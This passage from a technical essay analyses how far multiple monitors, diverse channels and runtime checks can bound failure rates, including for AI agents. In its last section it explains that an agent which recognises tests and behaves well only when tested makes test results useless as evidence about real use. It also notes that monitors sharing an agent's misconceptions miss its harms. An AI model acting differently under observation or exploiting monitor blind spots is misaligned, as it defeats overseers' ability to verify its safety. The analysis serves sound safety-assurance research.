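E[θ] is the average failure probability of a single program, so the first term is the product that independence would give. The second term is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Because a variance is never negative, separately written programs fail together, on average, at least as often as the product implies. The product is exact only if all inputs are equally hard.

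The result also applies to monitors if each is treated as a random draw from the monitors that developers might have built. In the table, a monitor always misses 1 harmful action in 1,000 overall, but the share of harmful actions that it can miss at all varies.

| Share of harmful actions that are hard | Chance that a monitor misses a hard one | Chance that two monitors both miss a harmful action |
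|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

Tests of a single monitor would give the same overall miss rate in all four cases. Additional monitors also help less than they would if their misses were independent. If 1% of harmful actions are hard, a third monitor makes it 10 times less likely that all the monitors miss, rather than 1,000 times. With majority voting, adding program versions can even do harm, because a wrong majority becomes more likely on inputs where most programmers would make a mistake.

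These formulas describe the average over all pairs that might have been chosen. A particular pair may do better or worse, and developers can influence which pair they get. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions that developers build by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

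P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or negative, and if it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion from a model of redundant hardware.

For example, one monitor might read only the agent's plan and miss 10% of the harmful actions that look innocent in the plan. Another might look only at what an action changes on the computer and miss 10% of the harmful actions whose effects appear later. If each type makes up 1% of harmful actions, each monitor has the usual miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If no action belongs to both types and the monitors miss nothing else, they never miss the same action.

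To use this result, a developer would have to show that no harmful action both looks innocent in the plan and has delayed effects, but a capable agent might well produce such an action. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) accept in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* that failures can be negatively associated in theory, but they know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system.

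Diversity may still be worth having. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Povyakalo report that these systems have apparently had no critical failure in very extensive use. But this evidence became available only after years of flying. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (*Modelling software design diversity*, 2001) find clear evidence that diversity can be expected to improve reliability, but no agreement about how much. Using two different monitors is therefore easier to justify than multiplying their miss rates.

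### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and people are experimenting with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers can also use several models as monitors at little extra cost. In both cases, the benefit depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap.

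*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when both the companies and the architectures were different. Using two monitors from different companies therefore does not make them independent.

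The 60% figure describes only the questions that both models got wrong, so it does not estimate P(B | A), the probability that one model errs when the other does. When two monitors that answer only "harmful" or "harmless" both miss, they always give the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often both miss the same case. The figure does suggest that many errors have a shared cause, since two models would be unlikely to choose the same wrong option that often by chance.

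*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), introduces a measure of model similarity that corrects for accuracy. This is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 80% of questions, however different their mistakes are. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resemble them.

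This preference for similar models suggests that there may also be dependence between the monitor and the agent it checks. Suppose a developer measures a monitor's miss rate on harmful actions written by people. If the agent and the monitor share a misconception, the agent may take a harmful action because it considers the action harmless, and the monitor may approve it for the same reason. Even a single monitor could then miss the agent's own mistakes at a much higher rate than the developer measured.

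Both studies use tasks that models often get wrong, so neither shows how strongly errors are correlated when each model errs only once in 1,000 cases. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, but if the trend towards similar mistakes has continued, multiplying failure probabilities is less justified for the newer models.

### What a test of independence can show

A developer can count the harmful actions that both monitors miss and compare that count with the number expected if the monitors failed independently, as Knight and Leveson did for programs. This test can reveal dependence, but it cannot establish that the dependence is small enough to justify a very small product of failure probabilities.

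Suppose that 5% of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, as before, and a developer tests both monitors on 10,000 harmful actions. Each monitor misses about ten, but there is a 60% chance that they never miss the same one. The developer might then conclude that the monitors are independent, although multiplying their miss rates gives a probability of both missing an action that is fifty times too low. A single shared miss would be strong evidence of dependence, because independent monitors would have one in only about 1% of such tests.

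The problem is worse at lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Two such programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and a developer who assumed independence would claim a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

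Butler and Finelli also calculate how much the probability of system failure depends on assuming independence. In their example, three programs run once a second, each fails on 1 execution in a million, and the system fails when at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they are not, it could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100. A more realistic model of dependence would not remove the difficulty, because researchers can check such a model only where joint failures are common enough to observe.

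A developer might instead claim that two monitors are independent once the difficulty of each action is taken into account. If this were true, the developer could multiply the monitors' miss rates separately for easy and hard actions, then average the results. Shah and Peters (2020) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that such claims are hard to test.

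For example, suppose two monitors each give every action a suspicion score, and a third number measures how hard the action is to judge. All three are continuous. The developer wants to test whether the suspicion scores are independent among actions of the same difficulty. Shah and Peters show that if a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution with this independence, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given dependence, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

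The reason is that differences in difficulty too fine for the sample to reveal could account for any pattern in the scores. A useful test therefore needs a further assumption, such as that suspicion changes smoothly with difficulty. The theorem does not apply to the simpler question of whether two monitors' misses are independent overall. That can be tested validly, but detecting dependence requires enough joint misses.

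### A complex channel and a simple one

Two small probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that failures are independent. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) multiply the probability that one channel fails by the probability that the other is imperfect. A channel is a component that can make the system safe on its own, and it is perfect if it would never fail to do so, however long it was in use.

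The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that the system fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, which makes a claim of perfection more plausible.

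Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B.

Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, and does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A is already known, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The conditional probability is therefore just p_A, and

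P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This step would not work with two failure probabilities. Learning that B failed on this demand would suggest that the demand is hard, which makes it more likely that A failed too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by conservatively assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The bound is useful only if p_B is small. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) consider a claim of perfection plausible for a very short program that has a simple task, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and that engineers have checked thoroughly. Such a claim can also be plausible if it covers only certain kinds of failure and a formal proof rules them out. One could estimate p_B from the share of similar programs that turned out to have faults, but Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting suitable statistics.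 Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, though they admit that assessors have no experience estimating them. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

For an AI agent, channel A could be a language model that reviews each action, and channel B a short program that blocks payments above a set limit. If the language model misses 1 forbidden payment in 1,000, and the developer is 99% sure that the program is perfect, multiplying the miss rate by the remaining 1% doubt gives 1 in 100,000. This figure applies only to harms that the program can block. Suppose that simple programs cover 90% of harmful actions, with the same 99% assurance, and that the language model misses 1 in 1,000 harmful actions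 of every kind. About 1 harmful action in 9,000 may get through, and almost all of the risk comes from the 10% that only the language model checks. It is hard to see how a short program could recognise a misleading summary or subtly flawed advice.

A second channel also creates more false alarms, since either channel can stop the system unnecessarily. If each monitor blocks 1 harmless action in 1,000, the two together could block up to 2 in 1,000.

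### The dependence that remains

The derivation treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but assessors have to estimate both, and their doubts about one may be linked to their doubts about the other. For example, if channel A fails in testing, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements. They would then have less confidence in channel B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that the system is certain to fail if such a fault exists. The bound becomes

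P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' own probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect, given no common fault.

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100. The bound is about 2 in 100,000, which is twenty times the figure for two independent channels that each have a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Improving the channels further would help very little. If P_A and P_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the bound at about 1 in 100,000.

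Littlewood and Rushby take their value of C, 1 in 100,000, from British nuclear guidance rather than from measurement. The guidance recommends that assessors never claim a lower probability for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think much smaller values could be defended for a simple two-channel system, but they prefer a cautious one because C also has to account for any other link between the assessors' doubts. For two AI monitors, C would have to cover mistakes in the policy that both apply and gaps in the log that both read.

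Littlewood and Rushby describe a fuel emergency that shows how such a fault can arise. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one seemed healthier. The computer it selected could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device checked the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer thus affected both the fuel control and the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably restricted the alarm to avoid false warnings.

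Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid having to estimate how an assessor's doubts about p_A and p_B are related. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 100 million, and the union bound limits the total doubt to 5% + 10% = 15%, however the doubts are related. This still leaves up to a 15% chance that the true probability is higher.

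If the assessor instead wants a single probability that the system will fail on the next demand, the remaining doubt can largely determine the answer. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10 million. But if the two doubts coincide, there may be a 5% chance that A always fails and B is imperfect, so Littlewood and Povyakalo can guarantee only that the probability of failure is at most about 5%.

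Better knowledge of the worst case would lower this bound. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 1 in 1,000 and p_B at most 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 1 in 100,000. Tests can make the limit on p_A credible, though never quite certain. The limit on p_B requires the assessor to be sure that at least 90% confidence that B is perfect is justified, which tests alone can rarely establish.

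## Does the bound survive a change in conditions?

A bound from test runs applies only to the distribution the runs came from. If testers leave out a situation that makes up 1% of runs in use, a system that fails on 1 test run in a million could fail on 1 run in 100 in use. Engineers can calculate how much a shift of a given size could raise the failure rate, but it is much harder to show that the shift is no larger than they assume.

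### What a sampled bound assumes

The Clopper–Pearson formula and the 3/n rule require independent test runs drawn from the distribution the system encounters in use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call this distribution the "operational profile" in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) concludes that testers must define the application's distribution well enough to draw fresh random samples from it. The paper rejects fixed test sets for certification because developers have a commercial reason to do well on them and some information about them would eventually reach training.

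Some statistical methods need only exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs carries no information. Suppose n test runs and the next run in use are exchangeable. If exactly one of these n + 1 runs fails, it is equally likely to be any of them. The probability that all the tests pass and the next run fails is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). This argument no longer holds if the run in use differs systematically from the tests, for example because it takes place a year later in another city.

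### Two ways to pay for a shift

Let P be the test distribution, Q the distribution in use, and F the set of cases in which a component breaks its contract. The total variation distance d between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of cases. Since F is one such set,

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + d.

If the violation probability in tests is at most 1 in 1,000 and the distance is 0.01, the bound in use is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. With the same distance, a bound of 1 in a million becomes 0.010001, about ten thousand times larger.

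The alternative is to multiply. Suppose that no case is more than r times as likely in use as in testing. Each case in F then contributes at most r times as much probability as before, so

Q(F) ≤ r × P(F).

With a ratio of 10, a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in a million becomes 1 in 100,000.

Whether adding or multiplying gives the tighter bound depends on the shift. Suppose the braking car meets fog on 1% of test runs and 10% of runs in use, and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.09 and the largest ratio is 10, so adding the distance raises a bound of 0.001 to 0.091, while multiplying by the ratio raises it only to 0.01. The lower figure is exact if the car fails only in fog. Suppose instead that 1 run in 10,000 in use involves a road layout that never appeared in testing. The ratio for that layout is infinite, so multiplying gives no bound, but adding gives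 0.0011.

Engineers can also combine the two methods by multiplying the bound by r for the cases where the ratio is at most r, then adding the probability of the remaining cases. If the car faces both the extra fog and the new layout, this gives 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101.

In these formulas, a "case" has to include everything that determines whether the component breaks its contract. If it includes only what the sensors record, the correct answer for a given recording may also change between testing and use. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the additive bound with an extra term for such changes. This term might raise the bound for a car that moves to a country with different road signs, even if its camera images looked much the same.

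Both corrections to the bound grow with the length of the run. If each of 100 successive steps has a ratio of up to 1.1, the ratio for the whole run can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If each step has a distance of up to 0.01, whatever happened in earlier steps, the distance for the whole run can reach about 0.63.

### Why data cannot certify a very small shift

To keep a bound close to 1 in a million after adding the distance to it, engineers would have to show that the distance is itself about 1 in a million. They could check how common a named situation is. If it doesn't appear in 3 million randomly chosen operating cases, they can say with 95% confidence that it makes up at most 1 in a million cases. But the distance covers every possible set of situations, including those nobody has thought of. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) notes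 that even in simple settings, the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of input features.

New kinds of situation are also hard to recognise in a sample, because every camera image differs from every earlier one. If testers could tell whether the component had broken its contract in each of the 3 million operating cases, they could apply the 3/n rule directly and would not need a shift bound. Comparing distributions therefore saves work only where inputs are easy to collect but breaches of the contract are hard to detect.

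The ratio is no easier to certify. If all the failures lie in a region with a test probability of 1 in a million, a million tests will include about one case from it, which is far too few to estimate how much more common the region is in use. About 300,000 operating cases with none from the region would show that its probability in use is at most 1 in 100,000. But engineers would need to know where the region is to run this check, and if they knew that, they could repair the component instead.

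Data can help more when only a few named conditions change. The car maker could use weather records from 3,000 randomly chosen trips to estimate the share of foggy trips to within about one percentage point, then recalculate the failure rate for the new mix of weather. This still assumes that the fog in the tests resembles the fog the cars encounter in use.

Researchers in domain adaptation, which studies how to train on one distribution for use on another, have tried to reduce the amount that a change in distribution adds to the bound. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the "discrepancy distance", which is the largest change between the two distributions in how often any two classifiers from a chosen family disagree. It ignores differences that do not affect these disagreement rates, so it can be much smaller than a distance that counts every difference. But according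 to Klivans and colleagues, every known algorithm for computing it takes exponential time even for simple families, and the resulting bound still has an extra term that depends on correct answers from the new distribution.

### Composition changes what each component sees

Shift can also come from within the system. Peper and colleagues describe the loop of perception and control in four equations:

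- sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- control policy: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here sₜ is the true state at time t, eₜ the state of the surroundings, oₜ the sensor reading, ŝₜ the estimated state and uₜ the action. An error in the estimate can change the action, which changes the next state and therefore the next sensor reading, so each component's inputs depend on the behaviour of all the others.

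Suppose testers give the braking car's planner artificial distance estimates that flicker from one moment to the next on 10% of runs. The planner violates its contract on 1 run in 1,000, always when the estimates flicker. The real perception network meets its own contract by keeping every estimate within the permitted error, but its estimates flicker on 50% of runs, so the planner fails on 5 runs in 1,000.

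Planning affects perception too. Suppose the perception tests use recordings from a human driver, who comes within 15 metres of the car ahead on 1% of runs, while the car's own planner comes that close on 10%. If perception violates its contract only at close range, its violation probability rises from 1 to 10 in 1,000. With 5 in 1,000 for planning and 1 in 1,000 for control, the system bound is now 16 in 1,000 instead of 3. The union bound is still valid, but two of the three original figures were measured on inputs unlike those the components receive in the full system.

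Errors can also reinforce each other. If perception overestimates the gap, the car brakes late and ends up closer to the vehicle ahead, where perception is less reliable. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues therefore treat an average error rate over all inputs as enough only if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. Otherwise, engineers need a claim about the particular input the system is facing.

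A proof for the planner would solve half the problem, because it covers every input that the contract allows, however often each occurs. If a component has no proof, engineers can test it inside the complete system, so that its inputs have the right distribution. But this weakens the case for reusing bounds after one component changes. If the car maker retrains perception, the planner receives different inputs, and its old bound may no longer apply.

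A shift caused by replacing the planner is easier to measure than a change in the outside world. Engineers can let the old planner drive and record what the new one would have done. In the same surroundings, the two planners produce identical runs until they first choose different actions. So if their choices differ at any point on only 1% of the old planner's runs, the distance between the two distributions of runs is at most 0.01. A perception bound of 1 in 1,000 then becomes 11 in 1,000 without any new perception tests. Preserving a bound of 1 in a million would take about 3 million runs with no differences, and a planner that passed such a test would hardly differ from the old one.

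### Which assumptions do engineers write down?

A reader can judge how much a change in conditions weakens a guarantee only if the researchers state its assumptions. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues examined how often researchers do this. They chose 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 concerned verification, 36 control and 25 runtime assurance. They marked every passage that stated a guarantee or a condition for one, and found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They developed labels by comparing the passages, until new papers fitted the existing labels. They grouped the 14 labels into four categories, and an assumption could have more than one label.

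Modelling assumptions, such as that a set of equations describes the vehicle well enough, received 53.8% of the labels. Sensing and perception together received 8.5%. Safety guarantees were the most common type, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of their conditions than of the conditions for performance guarantees. Papers rarely stated conditions on neural networks, even when their systems contained such networks. Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states, as the guarantee for the hill-climbing car did.

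These counts describe what authors wrote, and Li and colleagues did not check whether the assumptions held in any deployed system. Some authors may have left out assumptions for lack of space. The labels also involve judgement, and a second person coded only 10–20% of the sample. The pattern is still worrying for composed guarantees, because perception is usually the component whose conditions matter most. Li and colleagues recommend that authors state limits on sensor noise, missing data and detection errors, and show how the guarantee changes as those limits loosen. For the braking car, this would mean publishing the system bound for several levels of fog instead of one average.

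### Certificates from proxy data

Developers of AI systems often use a proxy for the evidence they want, such as a learned evaluator's verdict instead of a person's. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* (ICLR 2026) analyses how this substitution affects statistical certificates for alignment methods that enforce probabilistic limits on behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an early family of these methods, the Seldonian algorithms. The user sets a limit, such as a 5% probability of harm, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the data show with high confidence that it meets the limit.

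The ICLR paper puts a broad family of these methods into a single proof framework and identifies a failure that proxy data can cause. Inferred feedback and learned evaluators can make pieces of evidence depend on each other in ways the certificate's proof does not allow. A system can then appear certified while it violates its safety constraints. The paper also derives conditions under which certification is valid again.

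Suppose people label 1,000 outputs, a developer trains an evaluator on these labels, and the evaluator approves 100,000 new outputs. If each approval counted as an independent and correct observation, the 3/n rule would bound the rate of harmful outputs at 3 in 100,000. But if the evaluator never learned to recognise a kind of harm that occurs in 1% of outputs, it would approve all outputs with that harm. The true rate would then be more than 300 times the bound, and further approvals from the same evaluator would lower the bound without lowering the true rate. Training the system to increase the evaluator's approval rate could raise the true rate, since it would favour harmful outputs that the evaluator misses.

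*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which studies automated searches for new designs, suggests that a learned model may propose candidates freely, but that only real measurements may support the final conclusion. This rule keeps the conclusion valid however bad the model is. The paper also proves that a search can fail if it counts the model's predictions as measurements. It does not rule out using predictions that engineers have calibrated against real measurements.

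*ProxyGuard* (2026) sets a similar condition for synthetic data and data from another place or time. To justify the final claim, researchers must plan an audit before they see the target data, and draw a random sample that was not used to build the proxy, fit the model or choose thresholds.

An evaluator can still reduce the work of finding faults. But if people check a random sample of 3,000 outputs from actual use and find no harm, the bound is 1 in 1,000, however many other outputs the evaluator has approved. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), which tests systems against sampled proxies for what people want, acknowledges the related limit that all its guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution of proxies.

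### Can a test detect a harmful shift?

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine a learner that has labelled examples from the old distribution but only unlabelled ones from the new. They consider three assumptions:

- the inputs in the two distributions are similar;
- some classifier in the chosen family has a low error on both;
- the correct answer for any given input follows the same rule in both, which researchers call "covariate shift".

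Covariate shift is provably not enough by itself, and neither of the other two assumptions can be dropped. The proof of both claims applies to every learning method that has no labels from the new distribution.

Suppose engineers have tested a trained perception network only by day and now have a million unlabelled images taken at night. The images would be the same whether or not the network works on them. No calculation from these images and the daytime results can therefore show whether the network works at night, unless the engineers assume something about how it behaves in the dark.

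Ben David and colleagues also warn against reweighting, in which a learner gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. They construct pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, even though reweighting helps greatly in one and does serious damage in the other. The car maker who adjusts test results for the amount of fog therefore needs a reason from outside the data to think that fog is the difference that matters.

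Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. However, most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, which are often easy to collect. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people have read too much into one hardness result of this kind, because its proof does not apply to problems that are easy to learn when there is no shift.

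Klivans and colleagues avoid the impossibility results by allowing the learner to reject instead of returning a classifier. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the new distribution. If it accepts, the classifier it returns must have an error of at most ε on the new distribution, except with a small probability δ. If the two input distributions are the same, it must accept with probability at least 1 − δ, which rules out a learner that always rejects.

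One of their methods computes moments, which are averages of products of up to k input features, and rejects if the moments of the new inputs differ too much from those of the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. This works if the correct rule lies between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The squared gap between them is a polynomial, so its average stays small wherever the moments match. The test therefore doesn't need to detect differences between the distributions that the moments do not capture.

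The method makes no assumption about the distribution of new inputs, but most of the results require training inputs that follow a normal distribution or are uniformly random strings of bits. The correct rule must also belong to a simple family, such as small decision trees or halfspaces (classifiers with a single flat boundary). For some other families, including convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such method needs exponential time. Nobody knows how to show that the correct rule for recognising a pedestrian in an image belongs to a suitable family.

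When no rule in the family is right on both distributions, the bound gains another error term, proportional to λ, the smallest total error that any one rule makes on the two distributions together. Klivans and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this term, and nobody can measure λ without labels from the new distribution. So the test can detect harmful changes in the inputs but not every change in the correct answers.

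Reaching very small errors also takes a lot of computation. For general halfspaces with no λ term, the running time is about d raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, an ε of 1 in a million and a multiplier of 1, this is more than 10⁴¹ steps. For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, the running time grows only polynomially, so the difficulty depends partly on the family.

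Later work makes these tests more flexible. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) points out that the original form of testable learning, which checks a single distribution, may reject after tiny, harmless deviations. "Tolerant" versions accept small shifts, but the error bound in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds the tolerated shift as a term, like the additive term above. The bound also includes a/η + η, where a measures how badly the family fits the training data and the user chooses η. This sum is at least 2√a, so even if a is only 1 in a million, the bound cannot fall below 2 in 1,000.

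According to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), research continues to make structural assumptions about the training inputs and none about the new ones. A learner in this line of work may reject a whole batch of inputs or abstain on single ones. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a method that judges whole batches into one that abstains on single inputs, which is closer to what a system needs while it is running.

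### Runtime monitors

Engineers usually handle the risk of shift with a runtime monitor. If an assumption seems to have failed, the system hands control to a simpler controller, stops, or asks a person. The guarantee then doesn't depend on every assumption holding all the time.

A monitor has errors of its own. Let p be the probability that the system fails while its assumptions hold, q the probability that an assumption fails during a run, and m the share of those runs on which the monitor raises no alarm in time. Let a be the probability of an alarm, true or false, and f the share of alarms after which the fallback fails. By the union bound,

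P(system fails) ≤ p + qm + af.

Suppose the braking car's usual bound of 3 in 1,000 holds whenever its assumptions do, and those assumptions fail on 1% of runs. Without a monitor, the bound is 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013. A monitor that misses 5% of the runs where the assumptions fail, and raises a false alarm on 2% of all runs, will raise alarms on at most 3% of runs. If the fallback fails after 1% of alarms, the bound is 0.003 + 0.0005 + 0.0003 = 0.0038, so even a fairly crude monitor removes most of the increase caused by the shift.

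A claim of 1 in a million is much harder to support. If the assumptions still fail in 1% of runs, the monitor would have to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those runs. To show this, it would have to catch every one of about 30,000 examples of failed assumptions, and the examples would have to resemble the failures that will occur in use. The fallback's failure rate would have to be below 1 in 30,000 alarms, under the unusual conditions in which alarms occur. The monitor therefore reduces the original problem but leaves some of it in m and f.

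Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, prove that a system is safe under explicit assumptions, then build a monitor for each assumption. Each monitor reports a confidence that its assumption holds, instead of a simple alarm, and they combine these confidences. A monitor is well calibrated if, when it reports 90%, the assumption holds 90% of the time. They measure overconfidence separately because it matters more for safety than excessive caution.

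When two assumptions must both hold, the combined confidence is the product of the monitors' confidences, so two monitors that each report 90% give 81%. The combined error provably stays within a limit if the monitors are well calibrated and the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence, among other conditions. This limit is fairly loose. If each monitor can be wrong by up to 5 percentage points, the limit is at least 10 points on average.

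Ruchkin and colleagues describe assuming independence as conservative unless the assumptions fail from a shared cause. But when both assumptions must hold, a shared cause makes the independence estimate too low, which is the safe direction. If each assumption holds 90% of the time, independence gives 81%, while both could hold up to 90% of the time if they fail together. The union bound gives 80% without any knowledge of dependence, so assuming independence adds only one percentage point. Dependence matters more for redundant sensors and monitors, because a shared cause may disable both, as fog can with two sensors.

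Researchers tested the approach on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. Each had two monitors, one for the vehicle's state and one that checked whether recent observations fitted the model. Multiplying the two monitors' outputs predicted the car's safety with an average calibration error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 24 for the better single monitor. For the underwater vehicle, multiplying was hardly better than the best single monitor, with an error of 10.7 points compared with 11.1. In the worst of ten confidence ranges, multiplying overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in both studies.

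Some other ways of combining the monitors avoided overconfidence in one study, but none did so in both with the standard calibration. A reported confidence of 99% might therefore mean a chance of safety nearer 80%. Such a monitor can help decide when to hand over control, but its output cannot be used as a term in a bound of 1 in 1,000. Calibration also requires data on earlier failures and successes, so the reported confidence can become wrong when conditions change.

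Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues propose a monitor that groups a network's recorded behaviour into boxes, marks each box as good or bad, and accepts a decision only if it resembles those in a good box. Statistical tests would bound the error rate within each box and the chance that a future input falls outside all of them. The researchers leave combining the two bounds to future work, and the combined bound would still apply to the distribution in use. They also note that a monitor that accepts nothing would make the network perfectly safe but useless. Tighter assumptions make a system easier to verify but cause more alarms, and the system relies on its fallback at every alarm.

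### When is there a safe fallback?

A fallback needs a safe state to reach and enough time to reach it. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop if its vision system becomes unreliable, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A car can slow down in fog if the alarm comes early, but an alarm half a second before a collision is of little use. So engineers have to show that the backup can keep the system safe starting from any state in which the monitor may raise an alarm. The backup must also not depend on the assumption that failed. A simple controller with a safety proof gives no protection in fog if it gets its distances from the same blinded camera.

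For an AI agent, the obvious fallback is to pause and ask a person. This works well before the agent installs a program or sends a payment, since waiting usually does little harm, but it works badly halfway through moving a database, when stopping may leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Developers can create safe places to stop, for example by having the agent work on a copy and ask for approval before anything takes effect.

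Bensalem and colleagues, who designed the three layers of monitors for the care-home robot, concede that running one check after another may be too slow for fast control loops. They also point out that an overcautious layer could meet its safety contract by blocking every action. A fallback that is safe for the robot could therefore leave a resident without the help they need, such as being brought a glass of water.

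## What if the system recognises a test, or users attack it?

The bounds for the braking car assume that failures are accidental. A radar that receives the same echo in a test and on the road returns the same distance, and the weather does not depend on when the radar is weakest. An AI agent, however, may act differently when a task shows signs of being a test, and people may search for inputs that make it fail. In either case, a failure rate from tests can be correct and still be weak evidence of the failure rate in use.

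### Clean tests when behaviour differs

Suppose an agent breaks its contract with probability t on runs that it classifies as tests, and with probability u on runs that it classifies as real use. If it classifies every run correctly, then

P(no violation in n independent tests) = (1 − t)ⁿ

P(violation on a run in use) = u.

Test results cannot limit u, because u does not appear in the first line. After 3 million tests without a failure, the 3/n rule bounds t at 1 in a million with 95% confidence, but u could still be anything from 0 to 1.

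A system that can recognise a test creates an extreme form of distribution shift. If some sign appears in every test and never in real use, the distance between the two distributions is 1, and adding it to any bound makes the bound useless. Engineers could ignore the sign for a radar, because it would be irrelevant, but they can't assume it is irrelevant for an agent that responds to almost any detail of its instructions.

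Testers benefit if the agent sometimes fails to recognise a test. If it mistakes a share m of the tests for real use, its violation rate in tests is at least m × u, so n clean tests bound u at 3/(mn). With an m of 10%, 3 million clean tests bound u at 1 in 100,000. But testers would have to know m, and m counts only the tests in which the agent behaves as it would in use. An agent that behaves well at the slightest sign of a test could have a tiny m, even if it often guesses wrong when asked directly whether it is being tested.

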